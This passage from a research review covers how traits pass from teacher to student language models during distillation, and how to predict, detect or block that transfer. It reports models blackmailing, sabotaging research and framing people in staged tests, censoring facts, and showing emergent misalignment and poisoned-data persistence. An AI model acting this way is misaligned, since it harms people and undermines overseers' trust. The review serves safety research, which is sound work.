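| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much as without deletion |

The linear theory can reproduce all three rows. Suppose a student's date confusion equals one general weight on most prompts, and that weight plus a second one on prompts about dates. Training on Gemini's answers moves the confusion toward 1, and training on Olmo's moves it toward 0.

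When only the date prompts have Gemini's answers, the general weight stays at 0 and the second weight rises to 1, so the student is confused about dates. When the date prompts are deleted, Gemini's answers to the other prompts raise the general weight to 1, and the confusion carries over to dates. When the date prompts have Olmo's answers and the other prompts have Gemini's, the general weight is still 1, but the second weight falls to −1 and cancels it on dates.

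In this example, replacing the answers hides the trait on one kind of prompt but leaves the general disposition in place. The real students may not work this way, but a low score after replacement doesn't show that the disposition is gone.

Engels and colleagues consider a related explanation called persona selection. On this view, a model trained on many answers comes to behave like the kind of assistant that would have written all of them, and deleting a few hundred answers barely changes which kind that is. When they randomly mixed the two sets of answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they call mild evidence for such an explanation. Fewer Gemini answers were enough to increase blackmail. It rose when Gemini answered only 89 prompts, all from a collection called WildGuardMix and each with a refusal as one of its two answers. The blackmail results were noisy, though,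 so small differences between subsets may not mean much.

### The same pattern in open models

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Arthur Conmy repeated the work with models that anyone can download and published actual rates. Conmy usually took the teacher and student from different companies and trained the student on the teacher's answers to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every test, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The student's blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed lowered the rate to 8.7%.

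The censorship results are more striking, because the training data contained almost nothing to censor. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre about 44% of the time. A classifier flagged 4 of the teacher's 20,000 answers as touching on sensitive Chinese subjects. Conmy removed those 4 and used the rest to train a Llama model that had only been pretrained. The model then denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before this training. Conmy notes that answers about politics in general may have caused the increase.

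Adding 660 prompts about China, answered by the Qwen teacher, raised the rate to 48%. When a more honest model answered the same prompts instead, the rate fell to around 5%. As with blackmail, when the training data included a small number of answers close to the test, the student's behaviour depended heavily on them.

Conmy tested a simple persona-selection explanation for negative emotion, in which a Qwen student of Gemma 3 27B learns that it is Gemma and then behaves the way its pretraining text described Gemma. Conmy removed every answer that named Gemma, Google or related products and trained the student again. The retrained student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed as much distress as before.

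More aggressive filtering also had little effect. After one pass removed 1,011 answers with any sign of negative emotion, the student's average distress was 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 10. Removing 1,988 answers brought it to 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs. Even unfiltered students showed much less distress than their teacher, so the tendency that transferred was mild.

Not every student picked up the trait. A Qwen student of the blackmailing Gemma model blackmailed in at most 1% of tests. Conmy found only weak support for the idea that this student was less able to handle the tools in the test.

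### Traits in correct answers

A student can pick up a disposition even from correct answers to science questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and another copy to avoid the risk. Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both could answer correctly, and trained three smaller models from different companies on the answers.

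The students were then tested on business decisions in which the profitable option could hurt someone. A student based on IBM's Granite avoided the harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a Qwen2.5-7B student, the rates were 58.7% and 31.0%. Compliance with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so the students had not become more or less safe in every way.

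Tang and Yen looked for the source in divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would choose different next words. These made up about 2% of the text, and many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions reduced neither gap by more than a fraction of a point.

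A reader would see no sign of the trait in these words, but models with unrelated weights still learned it from them, perhaps because they associate the same subtle patterns in wording with the same kind of writer.

The effect also appeared with on-policy distillation, which uses no text from the teacher. Students of the harm-accepting teacher again avoided harm less often, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 points for Granite.

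### Why training on one bad habit can spread

Data can also show one kind of bad behaviour openly and teach the student others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, credit Jan Betley and colleagues with first demonstrating it in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and some then gave harmful answers to questions about power or social views. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

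In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

The student could have learned to give bad advice about money and nothing else. The linear theory suggests why it often learns more. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is $3a + b$ on finance and $3a$ on other subjects, where the weight $a$ affects every subject and the weight $b$ affects only finance. Both weights start at zero, and training raises the financial tendency to 1.

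Changing $b$ alone would fit the training data, but the weights would have to move a distance of 1. Gradient descent instead ends at $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, a distance of about 0.32. The tendency to give harmful answers on other subjects then rises to 0.9. The broad solution is easier to reach because the model already has a strong general direction for harmfulness, so a small movement along it is enough to fit the data.

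Several findings fit this account. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that a rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, but found no strong example that fitted the training data equally well. They searched on only one fine-tuning task, so this doesn't rule out a narrow solution.

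The account also predicts that the harm should stay narrow if the training context is distinctive enough. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that models trained on examples with strange system prompts misbehaved mainly on the subject of the training data or when the strange prompt was present. In the example, a distinctive prompt would make the specific weight count for more. If the tendency in training were $3a + 9b$, the tendency elsewhere would rise by only 0.1.

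But models don't always learn the broad solution. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. In their tests on medical data, stopping training early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. In the two-weight example, the harm spreads from the first step, so early stopping shouldn't help so much. The difference may arise because a small early shift doesn't show in sampled answers, or because the general direction becomes important only later in training.

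### When good conduct spreads, and when it doesn't

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training examples, but showing the behaviour is sometimes not enough. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions in staged dilemmas. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

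The first training examples closely resembled the tests. After training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, the model still misbehaved 15% of the time. The transcripts were the model's own ordinary answers with the failures removed, so they gave it little new to learn.

The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The actions in the transcripts were still good, but the answers now gave more reasons for them. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

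Training directly on dilemmas similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but didn't reduce misalignment in broader audits. Three million tokens from a very different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. The model trained on this advice also did better in the audits.

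Training on documents other than conversations also helped. In another experiment, training on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) together with stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

What a model learns from a set of examples can also depend on what it already associates with them from earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment fine-tuning but adopted different values, because each had first been trained on documents describing a different set of intended values.

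Success of this kind may be the exception. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a staged test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

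Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models showed no consistent spread of misbehaviour, so we can't simply conclude that bad behaviour spreads and good behaviour doesn't. Spread seems to depend more on whether the training changes something the model uses in many situations, such as its reasons for acting or its idea of what kind of assistant it is.

### Separating meaning from shared weights

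The improvements in Claude could in principle come partly from shared weights and not only from the reasons in the text. As in the number-sequence experiment, the student was the same model that wrote the answers, but without the instruction. But when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step in making the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The original answers also came from an instructed Claude, so a hidden trace of the instruction evidently wasn't enough to bring misbehaviour down to 1%. The visible content probably explains most of the improvement, although the rewriting model was given the constitution and could have left traces of its own.

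Training a model from another company on the same answers would test this more directly, but if that model didn't learn the behaviour, the result would be hard to interpret. Conmy's Nemotron and Qwen students both had different weights from their Gemma teacher, but only Nemotron learned to blackmail.

The most informative comparison would train two students on the same data, one starting from the teacher's original model and the other from a different model. If both learned other things from the data about equally well, any extra transfer to the first student would roughly measure what shared starting weights add. Tang and Yen's experiment did not allow this comparison because none of its three students started from its teacher's base model.

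If a model without the trait rewrites the teacher's text, a signal that depends on the teacher's exact choice of tokens should weaken, whereas one in the ideas or the structure of an argument should survive. Tang and Yen report that the difference between their students survived rewriting by other models. Particular words alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, even though excluding the divergence tokens had reduced it. Perhaps the teachers also differed in how they approached a problem, and a rewrite preserves that.

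The choice of rewriter matters because rewriting sometimes introduced shifts that depended on which model did it. In Blank and colleagues' work, for example, a teacher that preferred tigers passed on that preference through its own paraphrases.

Changing the teacher while keeping the prompts fixed, as Engels and colleagues did, shows that the answers carry the trait, but not whether they carry it through their meaning. Giving the same trait to teachers from different families and seeing which students acquire it would reveal more. Tang and Yen did this with a second pair of teachers, built on Mistral Small. These teachers differed from each other nearly as much as the Qwen teachers did, but much less of the difference reached the students. The Granite students barely differed, while students built on Ministral, from the same company as the teachers, kept the expected order with smaller differences.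 If the trait passed only through meanings that every model shares, the two pairs of teachers should have passed it on about equally well.

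## Can unwanted copying be predicted or prevented?

In small digit networks, researchers can predict almost perfectly, before training, how much a student will copy. No equally reliable test exists for language models. Most defences work against only one carrier (the part of the model or the data whose removal stops the transfer), and many require knowing the trait in advance.

### Predicting transfer from the first step

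Madl's prediction uses coverage, the cosine of the angle between the student's first step $s$ and the teacher's displacement $D$. A developer can calculate coverage before training the student, from the starting weights, the teacher's weights and the training inputs, without knowing the trait.

In the linear theory, the first step is proportional to $FD$, where $F = \text{avg}_x\,J(x)^\top J(x)$. Therefore

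$$\text{coverage} = \frac{s \cdot D}{|s|\,|D|} \approx \frac{D \cdot FD}{|D|\,|FD|}.$$

In the earlier model with two weights, $D = (3, -1)$ gave a step proportional to $(2, 2)$, so coverage is about 0.45. The numerator of coverage is the square from the one-step theorem. Alone, the numerator predicted nothing in Madl's tests, because a long first step can still go mostly in irrelevant directions. Dividing by the lengths of $D$ and the step measures how much of the step goes toward the teacher.

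Madl tested 54 kinds of noise image in a digit network and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between coverage and the student's accuracy. A coverage threshold that flagged 20% of the harmless conditions also flagged all 25 conditions in which the student read more than 30% of the digits. Madl then predicted the accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any student on them, and the predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. Even for the noise that Madl had expected to fail, the prediction was within one point of the student's score.

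The language-model tests used teachers that favoured a single word, with that word left out of the student's soft labels. Traits that transferred had higher coverage than traits that didn't in 94% of comparisons in Pythia-1B, but in only 49% in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is no better than chance. At the same 20% false-alarm rate, coverage missed 70% of the traits that transferred.

Even the success in Pythia was misleading. When Madl used a student from a separately trained version of Pythia-410M, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the trait transferred at least as well. These traits pass through relations between words that both versions share, so the transfer didn't depend on the weight alignment that coverage measured.

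Sycophancy does depend on the model's inner layers, but coverage was no better at predicting it. Coverage stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 whatever the training data, too narrow a range to rank the datasets. When Madl removed the part of the student's displacement that pointed toward the teacher, 80% to 88% of the sycophancy remained. Coverage also can't be calculated for a prompted teacher, whose displacement is zero, so it can't be used for most of the number-list experiments.

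### Looking for a shared direction in several students

Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, which looks for an unknown trait in the weights of trained student models. It assumes that all of a teacher model's outputs carry its trait, while the skills students learn from them vary by task.

1. The teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on each.
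2. The researchers calculate the average displacement of these students, $\bar\Delta$, and a table $S$ of how much the displacements vary around it.
3. They estimate the trait's direction as $\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, which favours directions in which the students moved consistently.

Suppose three students move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 5 and 8 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the mean displacement points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely along the trait.

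Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and its strength is unrelated to the strength of the skills. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine favourite animals and ten tasks, from number lists to news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the students trained on the other nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on that task. They report that this suppressed the preference without harming the student's performance on the task.

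To identify the trait, the researchers changed the student much further along the same direction. At five to eight times the change that removes the direction, students mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, although going past removal should reverse a preference. The preference probably returned and grew because the researchers edited LoRA's two small tables, $A$ and $B$, and reversing the sign of both leaves their product $BA$ unchanged.

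The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. With nine students and about 20 million adapter weights, there is almost certainly a direction along which all nine moved by exactly the same amount. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to inspect the result, but they give no false-alarm rate. They also used the same trait prompt for every task, which makes the assumption of consistency more likely to hold.

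### Looking for a prompt that explains the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts search the training data instead. Their method, SALVE, which they describe in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looks for the system prompt that makes the original model best at predicting the data. If the teacher wrote the data under prompt $s^*$, the average loss under any other prompt $s$ is

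$$L(s) = L(s^*) + \text{avg}_x\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler term can't be negative, so on average no prompt fits better than the teacher's own.

Trying every possible prompt is impractical, so SALVE first trains a soft prompt, a set of 128 adjustable vectors that take the place of the system prompt's words. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the vectors into words. The model writes several candidates for each sentence, and SALVE keeps those that best predict the data.

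SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from prompted Qwen teachers. The best earlier method did so in 7 of 20, and seven other methods never did. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher had an added steering vector. In about a third of those runs, its search found a prompt that named the animal but chose a different prompt that fitted the data better.

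Hu and colleagues also tested preference data that a model had selected to make students sycophantic or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt from which a second model could guess the trait. On randomly chosen preference data, the recovered prompts were almost always generic, which suggests that the method rarely raises false alarms.

SALVE also found the trait in number lists that had barely affected Llama students. Llama students did acquire the preferences from these lists when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. Training one student on a dataset and finding no effect therefore doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

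### Filtering and rewriting the data

Filtering targets traits that are visible in the data, but it often fails because the remaining data still carry the trait, as in the work on Gemini models. Madl excluded the 403 offensive terms on a public blocklist from the student's loss, but five of them still became 1,000 to 100,000 times more likely than before training. For each of the five, the blocklist included at most 5 of the 40 words with the most similar rows in the vocabulary layer.

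A developer could instead remove the examples with the largest estimated influence on a trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that this doesn't work reliably. The method also requires a measure of the trait.

Checking that the text has the right meaning isn't enough to prevent copying either. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged perfectly or almost perfectly faithful. Students trained on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases still named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than control students did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles but under 4 for wolves, elephants and owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for them still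 rose by 18.1 points.

In that experiment the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so they were the source of the trait rather than a defence against it. Blank and colleagues found that a single steering vector accounted for the preference in a similar experiment with tigers. Having another model rewrite the data to remove signals in the teacher's exact words can also fail. Madl recounts that Andrew Draganov and colleagues found a kind of poisoned data that survived eleven defences, including full paraphrasing and a filtering model that had been told what to look for.

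### Changing the student

Choosing a student from another base model protects mainly against accidental links in the teacher's weights, and it didn't help in Madl's single-word tests. The average probability of the favoured word rose to 0.58 in RedPajama-3B, a separately trained model, and to 0.53 in a copy of the teacher's original model.

For those traits, Madl's edit to the vocabulary layer works better. The edit separates the favoured word's row from its neighbours' rows. It nearly eliminated the transfer and left the model's other predictions almost unchanged.

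The edit requires knowing the word, but Madl could usually find it by comparing the trained student with 30 students whose teachers had no trait and picking the word whose probability had risen most unusually. This scan separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Editing all the rows at once, which doesn't require knowing the word, ruined the model before it removed the trait.

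Neither step worked for sycophancy. The scan detected that something had changed, but editing the words it flagged left the sycophancy as strong as before. In Pythia, storing the student's weights at lower precision during training cut the favoured word's probability from 0.51 to 0.04, but this too barely affected sycophancy.

### Why removing the gradient requires knowing the trait

In digit networks, Kitkana and Arora stopped the transfer by removing the part of each step that improved digit reading. If $g$ is the gradient of the trait loss and $s$ is the student's step, the corrected step is

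$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot g}{|g|^2}\,g.$$

Calculating $g$ for the formula requires examples of the trait, such as labelled digits or questions with the answer "cat". The imitation loss doesn't give this direction, because it measures only how well the student matches the teacher. The trait also doesn't stand out in the step, since the two gradients in that experiment were almost at right angles.

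A developer with the teacher's weights could instead remove the component along $D$ without naming any trait. But $D$ also contains the skills that distillation is meant to pass on. Removing that component from Madl's sycophantic students also left most of the sycophancy in place. Egan and colleagues note that several other defences also depend on knowing the trait, such as leaving divergence tokens out of the loss and removing a known steering vector.

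### Holding the student back early in training

Liminal training doesn't require knowing the trait. Yanagisawa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Liminal Training*, found that two small Qwen models acquired a trait in a sudden spike within the first 10 to 20 training steps. They therefore penalised early movement away from the original model's probabilities, the method that Kitkana and Arora later tried in digit networks:

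$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda(t)\;\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}\big).$$

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested the later version on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. In this version, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and fades to zero over three passes through the data. The spike was not a general pattern, because traits often rose, fell and rose again during training.

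The penalty nevertheless worked well. With number lists, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 without the penalty. With worked solutions to mathematics problems, it rose by 0.85 points instead of 3.3. The students' accuracy on a mathematics test improved by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although Llama-3-8B improved by 7.3 points less with the penalty.

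These figures average the trait over the whole of training, so a defence that only delayed the trait would also lower them. In digit networks, the same method did little more than delay the transfer. A large late increase is unlikely where the average rise was 0.2 points. But Gemma students trained on the mathematics solutions still averaged a rise of 4.1 points, and we can't tell from that average whether the defence prevented some of the trait or only delayed it.

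The timing of the penalty mattered in a further test, where the trait was visible in the training data. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher wrote its mathematics solutions in French, and a Qwen student trained on them answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. Liminal training kept this rate at the original 5.5%, while applying the penalty only in the last pass left it at 39.1%. With liminal training, the student also learned less mathematics, solving 51.8% of the problems, compared with 59.1% without the penalty and 29.3% before training.

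Yanagisawa and colleagues also stopped training once the student's loss levelled off, usually near the end of the first pass through the training data, but the students had already acquired the traits. Freezing some layers only partly reduced the transfer and left the students less skilled. Rewording the requests often failed to prevent the transfer too, though this was a weak test of paraphrasing because the teacher's answers stayed the same.

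Liminal training holds back every change to the student's outputs on the training text, rather than targeting a particular carrier. Its developers don't know why this suppresses the trait more than the skill. They also couldn't test it on misalignment, because they didn't get misalignment to transfer reliably in these models.
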